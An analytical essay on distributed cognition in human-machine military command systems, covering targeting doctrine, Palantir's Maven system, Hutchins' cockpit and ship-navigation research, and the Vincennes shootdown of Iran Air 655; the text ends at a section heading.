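# Distributed cognition in human-machine military command systems, and how it changes their design

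## What a military command system does, and which parts AI has taken over

A military command system consists of the people, procedures, networks, software and command posts through which a military force decides what to do and directs its units. For most of the twentieth century, people did nearly all the reading, comparing and interpreting, with help from maps, radios and later computers. Since 2017 the United States has been moving some of that work to AI software that picks out vehicles in satellite images, matches reports from different sensors and, more recently, proposes plans. Some military writers now describe the result in terms of distributed cognition, an approach that treats thinking as something people, tools and procedures do together. Pfaff (2026) makes the fullest recent case for designing command systems on that basis in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army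 War College Press.

### Command, control and the staff

*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's basic doctrine on command and control, defines it as the authority and direction that a properly designated commander exercises over assigned forces. No commander can do this alone, even at the lowest levels. The command system exists to support the commander's decisions, collect and maintain the information behind them, and turn them into orders.

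Mission command is the Army's preferred way of exercising that authority. The commander states the purpose of an operation, allots the resources and leaves subordinates to work out the method. The Army traces the idea to Prussian reformers who, after their defeat by Napoleon, concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Before 2019, the Army used "mission command" for the philosophy, a group of tasks and the supporting system. It separated them because its leaders had come to expect different things from the same term. Pfaff keeps the wider usage, so his "mission-command systems" are what the 2019 doctrine calls command and control systems, regardless of how much the people in them delegate.

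The commander's staff act on the commander's authority, with none of their own. They make routine decisions within limits the commander sets and provide analysis for the decisions the commander makes. In a large headquarters, the intelligence officer studies the enemy, the operations officer coordinates friendly units' actions, and a plans officer looks further ahead. The fire support coordinator, a senior artillery commander, advises on "fires", the military word for artillery, missiles and air-dropped weapons. A collection manager decides where drones, radars or patrols should look, and a staff judge advocate, the military lawyer, advises on the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

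These people need roughly the same view of the situation, which the common operational picture gives them. It is a map, usually digital, that shows the relevant forces and events and draws on data shared by more than one command. Paper maps with transparent overlays serve the same purpose when the network fails. Each headquarters tailors the picture to its own commander, so "common" describes the underlying data more than the screen. The U.S. Army acknowledges that the picture is often wrong because reports arrive late, someone misreports, or the enemy uses deception. It also distinguishes the picture from an understanding of the situation, which a commander reaches only by applying judgment to the display. It warns staffs against showing too much, since masses of data distract people from the few items that bear on a decision.

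### The targeting cycle

AI has entered targeting more deeply than any other part of command work. Targeting means choosing what to act against and matching a response to it. The response can be an explosive strike, but it can also be jamming a radio link or sending a message to an enemy unit. The U.S. Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023), divides the process into four functions: decide, detect, deliver and assess.

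The "decide" step produces most of the paperwork. The intelligence officer leads a study of the ground, the weather, the civilian population and the enemy's likely courses of action, and identifies what the enemy commander cannot do without. A targeting working group, chaired by the fire support coordinator, uses this study to write a high-payoff target list, which ranks the targets whose loss would most help the friendly plan. Fire support and intelligence staff then write target selection standards, which set how accurate and recent a report must be before anyone may treat what it describes as a target. The standards vary with the weapon. In the manual's example, cannon artillery needs an enemy battery's position to within 150 metres, while attack aircraft need it only to within a kilometre. An attack guidance matrix records when and how to engage each kind of target and what effect the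 commander wants. Other matrices match sensors and weapons to targets. The commander approves the main products and sets the acceptable level of risk.

During "detect", the collection manager converts the list into specific questions for specific sensors. Analysts compare the results with the selection standards. An artillery officer who sits with the intelligence section checks whether the object is on the list, how high it ranks and whether the report is good enough. Each type of target has an expected dwell time, the period it normally stays in one place, and a report older than that needs fresh confirmation. The U.S. Army makes operations officers responsible for directing this search, but Pfaff, working from the same manual, gives the lead to the intelligence officer and the collection team. In practice the two sections have to work out who leads, and the difference between the two accounts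 illustrates how hard it is to say who in a headquarters does the detecting.

"Deliver" is the engagement itself. The operations officer directs a unit or asset to act, on the fire support coordinator's recommendation. The people who run that asset confirm that it is available, in range and suited to the intended effect. Staff estimate the likely harm to civilians and civilian property. The law forbids an attack if that harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Final authority stays with the commander, who may delegate it.

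"Assess" means working out what a strike did. Battle damage assessment is mainly the intelligence section's job and covers the physical damage to the target, the effect on its ability to function, and the effect on the larger system it served, such as an air defence network. The staff also judges whether the munitions worked as expected and whether to strike again. All of this competes for sensors with the search for new targets, so a commander who wants to check the last strike may have to divert sensors from that search.

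The functions overlap, and staffs revise their lists as results come in. Targets that appear too late for the planned cycle go through dynamic targeting, a version of the cycle with less time and fewer resources.

Much American thinking about the speed of this process draws on the observe-orient-decide-act loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. In Boyd's loop, a combatant gathers information, makes sense of it, chooses and acts, then begins again because the action has changed the situation. Pfaff argues that AI has its most important effect in the "orient" step, where the combatant makes sense of the information. Software can speed up the linking of observations to context, but it can also distort it if the data are biased or the staff read a probability as a certainty.

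### The vehicles in the valley

Pfaff opens with an invented incident in which sensors pick up a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. The vehicles are too far apart for a defensive position and too irregularly arranged for an attack.

In a headquarters without AI, an analyst goes through the sensor data by eye and has to notice the vehicles' spacing, which looks routine at first glance. Whether the analyst finds it odd depends on what they remember of enemy formations. Even then, other sections hold the clues that might explain it. One has the electromagnetic signals, another has the reports of supply trucks, and a third has the intercepted radio traffic. The analyst and these sections compare notes through conversations, briefings and repeated requests, and have to work out which reports describe the same thing. By the time they have an explanation, the enemy may have finished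 positioning whatever the vehicles were screening.

With AI, a pattern-recognition model flags the formation as anomalous as soon as the data arrive. Soldiers in the operations centre consider what could explain it. The vehicles might be a feint, or they might be protecting nearby air defences, long-range artillery or a command post. The soldiers adjust the model to search for signals, logistics movements and communications that would fit either explanation. Without prompting, the model also searches past intelligence and operational reports for similar cases. It revises its output as more data are collected.

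In this version, the machine flags and correlates, and the soldiers come up with the feint and the hidden asset as possible explanations. Later in the monograph, Pfaff adds that some systems can also generate candidate explanations and courses of action. With such a system in the valley, the operations centre would receive the anomaly already labelled "possible feint" or "possible air defence site". That would divide the work differently and carry different risks. The story also ends before anyone learns what the vehicles were doing, so it illustrates a way of working but cannot show that it is effective.

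The comparison is also unfair, as Pfaff acknowledges. He calls the non-AI system "an intentional straw man", a baseline meant to make the change visible, and notes that the Army had already improved on it. The 2023 targeting manual supports this. It puts an artillery officer inside the intelligence section to help develop, nominate and prioritise targets, and it requires the staff to send further sensors when an identification is too uncertain. Staffs were therefore already forming ideas about odd observations and then looking for evidence. The AI version adds a detector that does not depend on one analyst's attention, and a much faster search across sections. The example cannot be used to measure how much faster, because its non-AI system was designed to be slow.

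That search works only if the data can meet. Pfaff takes his account of how they meet from Joseph O'Callaghan, the Army colonel who led the adoption of AI for artillery targeting at the XVIII Airborne Corps and whose own monograph is unpublished. O'Callaghan sorts military data into three layers:

- Foundational data change slowly and give everyone the same baseline: terrain, supply networks, policy, strategic intelligence.
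- Contextual data describe the current campaign, combining operational, intelligence, supply and public information so that a headquarters can relate events to its plans.
- Situational data come from sensors, weapons and operators in contact with the enemy, and change by the minute.

In the valley, the map and the enemy's known doctrine are foundational information, recent reporting on the enemy's units and supplies is contextual, and the vehicles' positions this morning are situational. A shared set of categories, which software engineers call an ontology, lets a program link entries in all three that concern the same thing. Analysts then attach information to an object, such as this group of vehicles or that road junction, instead of filing it by the section that collected it. Much of what looks like machine insight in the second telling depends on these links. If the signals section's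 data are never attached to the shared object, no model can correlate them with the vehicles.

### From Scarlet Dragon to every combatant command

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops, comes closest to Pfaff's second telling. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters whose units deploy at short notice, shaped the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the corps's version at the time. That version gathered data from many sensors, including commercial and military satellites that fire support staff could not easily access before. Computer-vision algorithms highlighted images for analysts to review.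 The software then passed a proposed strike from the analyst to the people choosing targets, then to the firing unit, and back to the analysts examining the damage.

Only one of those functions, the first pass over the images in the "detect" step of the targeting cycle, replaced a piece of human perception. The rest moved information and requests between people who still made the choices. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes that first pass in more detail. Algorithms search optical and radar satellite images for objects such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, and the detections appear in Maven for the whole staff in real time. The artillery officer and the imagery analysts see them at the same time, which removes one of the handovers in the valley story.

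In the same brief, Probasco reported that the corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps did it with roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with the more than 2,000 staff who supported the Iraq cell. This is the best-known number about AI in command, and Pfaff cites the reduction as evidence that AI redistributes mental work as well as speeding it up.

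The figure is good evidence that a small cell with modern software can do what once took a very large organisation, but it does not show how much of the saving is due to AI. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, without attributing quotations, and watched one development exercise. They were studying how the military had managed to buy and build the software, and they deliberately left out operational detail, so the brief does not give the measure on which the two cells were equal. One cell was fighting a war while the other was training. The headcounts may also cover different kinds of people, since 20 is the size of a cell and 2,000 sounds like everyone who supported one. At least 21 companies contributed to the system, and their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. Probasco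 credits the gain to satellite access and digital paperwork as well as the algorithms, and networks improved over the two decades between the cases.

Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave Maven a "C", according to *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. Probasco found that changes in the weather had degraded one algorithm until soldiers and developers reworked it, and that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. According to the brief, Army leaders also hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target, or one every 3.6 seconds, but had not reported reaching that rate.

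Maven has since spread well beyond one corps. By March 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations in a particular region or for a particular function, was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines had used the system in a single month before an August training summit, and that a Maven application had replaced the service's manual process for filing situation reports. Such reports have long been a routine part of headquarters work, and the change affects far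 more people than target detection does.

Terrill also cites officials who say that, in the 2026 campaign against Iran, about 6 million pages of text were processed daily for intelligence and operations, and more than 2,000 distinct targets were identified and bombed with Maven's help in the first 96 hours. That averages roughly 21 targets an hour. These figures measure volume, not how many targets a machine found first, how many suggestions people rejected, or how often the machine or the people were mistaken.

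Less has been published about Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's programme to replace its older command software and networks. Pfaff, drawing on an Army briefing from November 2025, reports that the programme's Ivy Sting exercises had grown from one firing system linked to one command node to three systems linked to six nodes. Sensors, logistics and casualty evacuation were to follow in later exercises. Pfaff describes the programme as building increasingly complex "distributed cognitive networks", but these figures count connections between machines. They show that data can travel but don't measure how anyone interpreted the data.

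GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, gives its workforce access to commercial chatbots. It is in use as a general office and research tool. A staff officer can draft an estimate with it, but it does not run the targeting cycle. Agent Network, a project in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, aims to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) to help with battle management, from campaign planning to strikes. Its inclusion in the strategy is not evidence that such agents have been fielded.

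Planned uses of AI are becoming actual uses fastest in Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists generative AI and AI-enabled planning among its functions, alongside the older image detection. In April, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley, who said that officials identify a target, work with the system to find the best asset to strike it, select one of several approaches and move directly to carrying it out, "all from one system". Stanley was presenting a product and gave no error rates. If headquarters do work this way, though, software now helps match weapons to targets, which the fire support coordinator and the operations officer used to do themselves. They would still choose, but from options that the software had helped to draw up.

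## What distributed cognition means

Researchers who study distributed cognition treat an officer, the software, the map and the procedures that connect them as a single system, and study how information changes as it moves through that system. This way they do not have to decide whether the officer or the software worked out what to do, which is hard to say when the software draws up the options and the officer picks one. The approach came out of research on US Navy ships in the 1980s, before headquarters used AI, and its clearest worked example is an airliner's cockpit.

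### The definition and the method

Cognitive scientists usually explain what a person does by asking how the mind represents information and how it transforms and combines those representations. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins asks the same questions about a whole cockpit. A representation here is anything that carries information for the task, such as a dial, a printed card, a spoken number or a pilot's memory. The cockpit is in one respect easier to study than a pilot's mind, because researchers can watch a pilot open a booklet or read a number aloud but have to infer what goes on in the pilot's head.

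Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, define the approach by two principles. The first is that the boundary of a cognitive process depends on the functional relationships among its elements, regardless of where they are. A satellite analyst on another continent is part of a headquarters' targeting system if their report changes the target list. An officer who sits beside the targeting staff but is working on leave rosters is outside it. The second principle is that a cognitive process can include handling objects and passing reports around, as well as reasoning inside someone's head. A process can therefore spread across several people, or between people and objects. It can also spread over time, when someone prepares a result that shapes later work.

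The main research method is cognitive ethnography, in which researchers watch, record and interview people doing a job, and learn enough of the work to understand what those people are doing. Hutchins observed more than 100 flights from airline cockpits, holds a commercial pilot's certificate and completed the training course for the Boeing 747-400. Some findings come only from watching. For example, Hollan and his co-authors report that pilots routinely put the weather radar's test pattern on the screen to remind themselves that a fuel transfer is still running. They recommend experiments for questions that observation leaves open, such as what a pilot is looking at when judging speed.

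Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, describes distributed cognition as a perspective that makes no empirical claims of its own, so no experiment could prove or disprove it. When Pfaff calls a headquarters a distributed cognitive system, he is choosing what to study rather than reporting a finding. Testable claims come later, for example that a certain display helps a staff catch more mistakes.

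### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

An airliner's wing is designed for fast flight and gives too little lift at low speed. Before landing, the crew extend panels called slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing and change its shape. Each setting has a minimum manoeuvring speed, which is a safe margin above the speed at which the wing stalls and the aircraft loses height. The crew cannot fully extend the panels early, because the air at high speed puts heavy loads on them. They have to match settings to speeds fairly precisely, and the right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight.

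Hutchins describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 do this. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's gross weight from the fuel panel. In the example it is 121,600 pounds. A booklet holds a card for each weight, usually in steps of 2,000 pounds, so the pilot opens it at 122,000 and puts it where both pilots can see it. Among the speeds on the card are these:

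- 227 knots, the minimum with slats and flaps retracted
- 177 knots, the minimum with only the slats extended
- 152 knots, the minimum with flaps at 15 degrees
- 128 knots, the landing speed with flaps at 40 degrees.

One pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying reads them back. Each then slides four small pointers, called speed bugs, to those values on the rim of their own airspeed dial. As the aircraft slows, the needle approaches one bug after another. The pilot flying calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the flap handle.

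The speeds are now in several places, and they last for different lengths of time. The booklet holds them for the life of the aircraft. The open card also records which weight the crew chose for this landing. The spoken numbers vanish at once, the bugs keep their positions through the approach, and nobody knows how long the pilots remember the speeds. Hutchins rejects the common description of the bugs as a memory aid because they don't improve the pilots' memory. They let the crew do the job while remembering less, so he attributes the remembering to the cockpit as a whole. This affects what a researcher would measure, since testing both pilots' memory would be a poor way to predict whether the flaps will come out at the right speed.

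Cognitive offloading means moving part of a mental task onto something outside the head. Pfaff illustrates it with the philosophers Ronald Giere and Barton Moffatt's example of multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper. The person sets out the problem and recalls the single-digit products, while the paper keeps the intermediate results. Offloading can also change the kind of task that remains, as it does in the cockpit. Instead of remembering a speed, finding it on the scale and comparing it with the needle, a pilot using speed bugs only has to see how close the needle is to a pointer.

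An orange pointer called the salmon bug marks the target speed on the dial. On final approach, the pilot not flying must call out any deviation of more than five knots from that speed. The pilot could subtract one speed from the other, but the base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide on that part of the dial, so it is enough to see whether the needle is pointing at any part of it. Pilots found this use for the width of the base, which the designers of a similar pointer in the Boeing 757 and 767 had not planned. The engineer who wrote the specifications for that instrument told Hutchins that the specifications did not set the width. The drawings made the base fit between two large tick marks so that it would never hide more than one.

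Designers can easily remove such a feature without noticing. Hollan and colleagues report that Airbus, Boeing, Fokker and McDonnell Douglas all replaced the round airspeed dial in their most advanced cockpits with a digital strip, or "tape". The tape gave the airspeed but lacked the features pilots used to judge it by eye. For the 737-700, Boeing went back to a copy of the old dial, drawn on a screen. Hollan's group based this criticism on watching pilots use the instruments. They give no error rates for the two displays and had not yet run the eye-movement experiments they proposed. Even so, the episode is a warning for anyone replacing a headquarters' map boards or voice reports with software, since the new version can carry the same data and still make the work harder.

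The cockpit also has a great deal of redundancy. During the final checklist, each pilot compares their bugs with the other pilot's and with the card. The card shows the weight as well as the speeds and normally sits a few inches below the fuel panel, so either pilot can notice that the booklet is open at the wrong page. These checks are good at catching copying mistakes but weaker at catching a wrong weight reading, because the card, the spoken numbers and both dials would all give the same wrong speeds. A pilot might still notice that the speeds were unusual for that type of aircraft. Hutchins never saw a crew fail to compute and set the speeds, but he gives a stylised description of the procedure and does not count how often each check caught a mistake.

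### The Navy origins of the idea

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats a ship's navigation team as the unit that computes the ship's position. He describes that computation as information passing from one medium to another, through people as well as instruments. He became interested in navigation teams in November 1980, while aboard a US Navy ship to study how sailors ran its steam engines, and began studying them in 1984 as a civilian researcher for the Navy.

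Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarise how a team of up to ten people fixes the position of a ship moving through harbour, usually every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks between them and read each bearing from a scale. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter turns each bearing into a line on the chart, and the ship lies inside the small triangle where the three lines cross. No one on the team is aware of everything going on at any moment.

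Two lines would be enough to locate the ship. The third exposes mistakes, because the triangle grows if any bearing is wrong. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed teams on several ships and found that they made errors surprisingly often but caught and corrected virtually all of them. That result would not include errors that neither the team nor the researchers noticed.

The researchers give two main reasons why the teams did so well. Sailors start by taking bearings and later move up to plotting, so the person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. Team members can also see or overhear much of each other's work. The researchers call the part of the work that a person can observe that person's "horizon of observation". But monitoring others across a wide horizon takes attention, which is scarce when the workload is high. In *Cognition in the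 Wild*, Hutchins also concludes from computer simulations of communicating groups that more communication is not always better.

### Tracing the vehicles in the valley

The same method works for the widely spaced armoured vehicles that a model flags as anomalous. Pfaff maps which officers and tools take part in each stage of targeting. The table follows one observation through those stages, using the targeting roles and products of a US headquarters. It assumes that the staff eventually recommend a strike, although Pfaff's story ends before that point. Because the incident is invented, the losses are ones that such a system could produce rather than ones that were observed.

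| Representation | Who or what holds it | What the next transfer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor return: an image or radar echo | Sensor and data store | Ground detail that fits none of the model's categories, such as wheel tracks |
| Detections: vehicle type, position, time and a confidence score | Detection software | Doubtful detections that fall below the cut-off |
| Anomaly flag on the group of vehicles | Pattern-recognition model and the staff's display | What the model treated as a normal formation, and how far this one departs from it |
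| Shared object, with signals, supply reports and past cases attached | Data platform | Reports that nobody linked, and the fact that two reports came from one source |
| Possible explanations: a feint, or cover for a hidden asset | Soldiers in the operations centre, in speech and notes | Explanations that nobody wrote down, and the reasons for preferring one |
| Target nomination, checked against the selection standards | Intelligence section and its artillery officer | The degree of doubt, once the answer becomes "meets the standard" |
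| Recommendation to strike, with a weapon and an estimate of civilian harm | Fire support coordinator, operations officer and military lawyer | Options that the staff rejected |
| Order | Commander, then the firing unit | Most of the reasoning, since the unit receives a target, a time and an intended effect |

Losing information in a transfer is often useful. A bearing taker reduces a lighthouse and a stretch of coast to three digits, which fit in a short spoken message. The plotter can use the chart to turn those digits back into a direction. In the valley, an analyst who doubts a detection can similarly recover detail by reopening the image. The later transfers are harder to reverse. A commander who reads "probable air defence site" cannot tell that half the people in the room thought the vehicles were a feint.

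A staff without AI loses information too: the whole trace ends in its first row if the analyst takes the spacing for routine.

Images, radio signals and truck movements could also check one another, roughly as the ship's third line checks the other two, provided the sources are independent. Two reports based on the same drone flight will agree even if the drone's operator was mistaken. The staff's questions matter too, because if they lead the model to search only for signs of a feint or a hidden asset, signs that fit neither may never reach the soldiers.

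### How it differs from similar ideas

In *What Is a Cognitive System?*, Lintern (2007) contrasts "distributed" with two related terms, "shared" and "joint", which are common in research on cognitive systems, team training and situation awareness.

Distributed cognition differs from division of labour, which concerns who does which part of a job. A pilot flying alone divides the work with nobody, but cognition is still distributed between the pilot and the instruments. The salmon bug on the airspeed indicator records the target speed and lets the pilot see how far the actual speed is from it without subtracting. Soldiers who pass boxes along a line divide their labour, but their work involves little distributed cognition because they do little to transform information.

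In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind, the idea that a person and an outside object can sometimes form one cognitive system. Hutchins points out that this idea covers only thinking that reaches beyond the person, and that it assumes an individual at the centre. He uses a queue at a service counter to show how distributed cognition differs. The line of people records who arrived first, but it is not an extension of any one person's mind.

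A joint cognitive system is also a combination of people and machines, but the engineers who use the term focus on control. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* defines a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour based on experience to meet specific needs, and so can control what it does. Suppose two crews hold exactly the right speed on approach, one using a round dial and the other a digital tape. The two cockpits control speed equally well, but a study of distributed cognition would find a difference, because one crew judges distances on the dial by eye while the other reads and compares numbers.

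Shared mental models are the common understanding of tasks and roles that lets team members anticipate one another. Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, treat them as part of team cognition, which they discuss alongside distributed cognition. The navigation team shows that people can work together while thinking about the same thing differently. The bearing taker may think of a bearing as only three digits on a scale, while the plotter has to think of it as a direction. Seifert and Hutchins found that these different views help the team, since people in different jobs notice different mistakes. The drawback is that bearing takers pass on implausible numbers they would have questioned if they had been thinking about directions.

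Human-machine teaming usually concerns how well a person works with a particular machine. An imagery analyst, for example, may know exactly when to trust the detection software and when to overrule it. But if the analyst's findings never reach the shared record of the vehicles, the headquarters has still failed, however well the analyst and software worked together. Pfaff thinks most attempts to optimise military AI concentrate on the human-machine pair and neglect the system around it.

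### What AI adds

A speed card also selects and transforms information. It gives a set of speeds for each weight, and those speeds will be the same next year. The pilots cannot see how the manufacturer calculated them, but they can check nearly everything else. The weight and the speeds are on the same card, the unused cards are still in the booklet, and the operating manual has a table to compare the speeds with.

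A neural network of the kind that might flag the vehicles gives its users much less to check. Its output depends on a very large number of numerical settings that come from training, and analysts have no list of rules to look up. As Pfaff notes, users generally do not know which data counted towards a result or how much. They can check a vehicle that the model detected by opening the image, but vehicles it missed are much harder to find because they may be in any of thousands of images that no one has time to open. If developers retrain the model or soldiers adjust its settings, it may also no longer flag a formation that it flagged last month.

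Jacobsen and colleagues describe a similar problem in automated ports. In their scenario, a scheduling system keeps favouring a crane because of its past reliability, without accounting for recent wear. Remote supervisors may struggle to tell why the system retrieved that history, or how earlier decisions shaped its advice. The researchers suggest, as a direction for research, that operators should be able to view, question and edit what such a system stores, but they did not test this.

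People can be hard to inspect as well. An experienced analyst may be unable to explain why the spacing of some vehicles looks wrong. But colleagues can question the analyst, and those who have done the same job can often guess where the analyst slipped, much as a plotter can with a bearing taker. Nobody in a headquarters has searched images the way the model does, so they lack that experience when trying to work out where it went wrong. If fewer analysts learn by searching images themselves, fewer senior people may also know what a missed vehicle looks like.

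Pfaff has the same worry in more general terms, that as people offload more of their thinking to machines, they may lose sight of how conclusions were reached and become worse at noticing bad ones. He goes too far in saying that older systems did not have this risk. Speed bugs also spare pilots from thinking about the numbers, and a pilot who watches only the bug depends on someone having put it in the right place. Airlines deal with that by giving the crew a card and a checklist that makes them reread it. An analyst who wants to check an anomaly flag has no printed answer to compare it with, and has to look for other evidence about the vehicles.

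## Why study the whole system and not each member

An analyst who wants more evidence about a flagged formation will usually get it from colleagues. If those colleagues all rely on the same source, their agreement adds little, just as a second report from the same drone flight would. Knowing how good each colleague is would not reveal that they share a source.

The argument for taking the whole command system as the unit of analysis generalises from examples like this:

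1. The outcomes of command depend on how the members of the system, human and machine, connect with one another.
2. Nobody can work out that dependence by examining each member alone.
3. Explanations and repairs should address whatever the outcomes depend on.
4. The whole system is therefore a better unit of analysis than any single member.

Pfaff relies on a similar argument when he claims that knowledge emerges from interactions among people, models, networks and their environment. The premises need separate tests, because someone could accept that connections matter and still think the best fix is to train one officer better.

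### Three analysts and one question

Suppose three analysts each judge whether vehicles in a valley are a feint. Each is right 80% of the time, and the headquarters accepts the majority judgment. If they work independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If two analysts copy the first, the majority is right only when the first analyst is, which is 80% of the time.

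| How the analysts work | Each analyst is right | The majority is right | The group is right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three independently | 80% | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| One copies another, the third works alone | 80% | 80% | 94.1% |
| Two copy the first | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If one of the three analysts copies another, the majority vote is no more accurate than a single analyst, because the copier and the original always outvote the third. The last column matters to a commander who hears only that the staff agree. Their agreement is strong evidence if they judged independently, but it adds nothing to the first analyst's judgment if the others copied it.

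The second column supports the premise that examining members alone is not enough, since every analyst gets the same score in all three arrangements. The system consists only of its members and their relations. Copying is something individual analysts do, and anyone could discover it by asking each of them where their answer came from, but that means asking about the relations between analysts.

Independence can make a group less accurate. If the enemy's deception is good enough that each analyst is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three independent analysts is right 35.2% of the time. If two copy the third, the majority is right 40% of the time. To choose between these arrangements, a designer has to know how accurate the members are as well as how they connect.

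The premise about repair is the weakest of the three. If two analysts in a headquarters copy the first, separating them could raise the group's accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. Training the first analyst to be right 90% of the time would raise it to 90% with no other change. Outcomes depend on both the members and the connections between them, so the sensible repair is whichever is cheaper or more reliable. The argument therefore justifies starting with the whole system, where a designer can see both options, but it does not show that the repair must be to the connections.

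### Networks that agree too quickly

In a headquarters, staff talk to one another, change their minds and then advise a commander who decides, and votes are rare. Hutchins modelled this kind of process in simulations he published in 1991 and developed in *Cognition in the Wild*. He had in mind teams such as a ship's bridge crew or a shift at a nuclear power plant, whose members have to maintain an interpretation of a situation that may be too complex for one person to understand.

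He represented each person as a small network of hypotheses. Consistent hypotheses strengthen each other and conflicting ones weaken each other until the network settles on a coherent set. In the valley, "these vehicles are a feint" would support "the main attack will come elsewhere" and weaken "they are guarding a missile battery". Once a network favors one interpretation, evidence for another has little effect on it. This confirmation bias results from the way the hypotheses support one another.

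The simulated people could differ in which hypotheses they thought belonged together, what evidence they could see and what they believed at the start. Hutchins then linked them so that one person's beliefs influenced another's, and varied who was linked to whom and how strong the influence was, which he called persuasiveness. Without links, people with different starting points reached different interpretations. When Hutchins restarted the same community with greater persuasiveness, its members rushed in groups to one interpretation or another and then responded only a little to new evidence. With rich enough communication, the group could be more biased than any of its members alone. The members were the same in each run, so testing them one by one could not have predicted the difference.

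Hutchins points out that a group gains nothing from a wider search if one network has the authority to decide for everyone and the others cannot give it their evidence. A staff therefore needs enough separation to form different views, and then enough contact to compare them.

These simple models show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens in real headquarters. Hutchins also cites a 1982 study by Buckhout, in which groups of witnesses produced joint descriptions of a suspect that were more complete than individual ones but contained more false details. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2024) found in later models that moderate confirmation bias often helps a group to learn, though a stronger bias can hurt it. One likely reason is that slightly stubborn members keep testing an unpopular idea for longer. Replacing every stubborn analyst with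 an open-minded one might therefore make a commander's staff worse.

Zollman (2025) distinguishes research that traces group errors to individual psychology from research that traces them to structures such as communication patterns. These two causes can be hard to separate in a real case, as in the best-documented one in naval command.

### The shooting down of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), attributed much of what went wrong to the mental state of individual sailors, which makes the incident a hard case for anyone who wants to study the whole system.

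The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between the first radar detection and the missile's impact. Captain Will Rogers III had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he was occupied with the boats for much of that time. His crew told him that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter and was descending towards the ship. Both reports were wrong. The data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combined radar, computer and weapons system, show that the aircraft climbed steadily until the missile hit it.

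The origin of the F-14 report is fairly clear. The sailor responsible for identification selected the aircraft on a console as it left the airport. The device that queried aircraft transponders did not automatically follow the selected aircraft, so it remained set to the airport. Fogarty concluded that it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried signals unusually far. The sailor announced an F-14, and another crew member labeled the contact as one on the large shared display.

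The false descent is harder to explain. As the aircraft came within about 15 nautical miles, the tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports over an internal voice circuit, began to call out falling altitudes. The coordinator's own console would have shown them rising. The captain's air-defence adviser had a similar readout in front of him but passed the report on without checking it. After consulting Navy medical staff, Fogarty attributed the error to stress, fixation on the task and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously make the data fit that expectation. The inquiry also allowed that the coordinator might simply have swapped range and altitude, or that listeners might have heard falling ranges as falling altitudes. When parts of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators were blamed, not Aegis.

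*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, offers another explanation. Ships that share radar data give each contact a track number so that they can all refer to it. *Vincennes* tracked the airliner as 4474, but the frigate *Sides* reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis combined the two tracks under 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting anyone. Another American ship then gave 4474 to an A-6, a Navy attack aircraft over 100 miles away, and that track reached *Vincennes* through the data link.

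When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and got the data for the A-6, which was descending at 459 knots. Aegis also kept an unchanging internal number for the airliner, but the operators could not see it.

### What the evidence supports about the false descent

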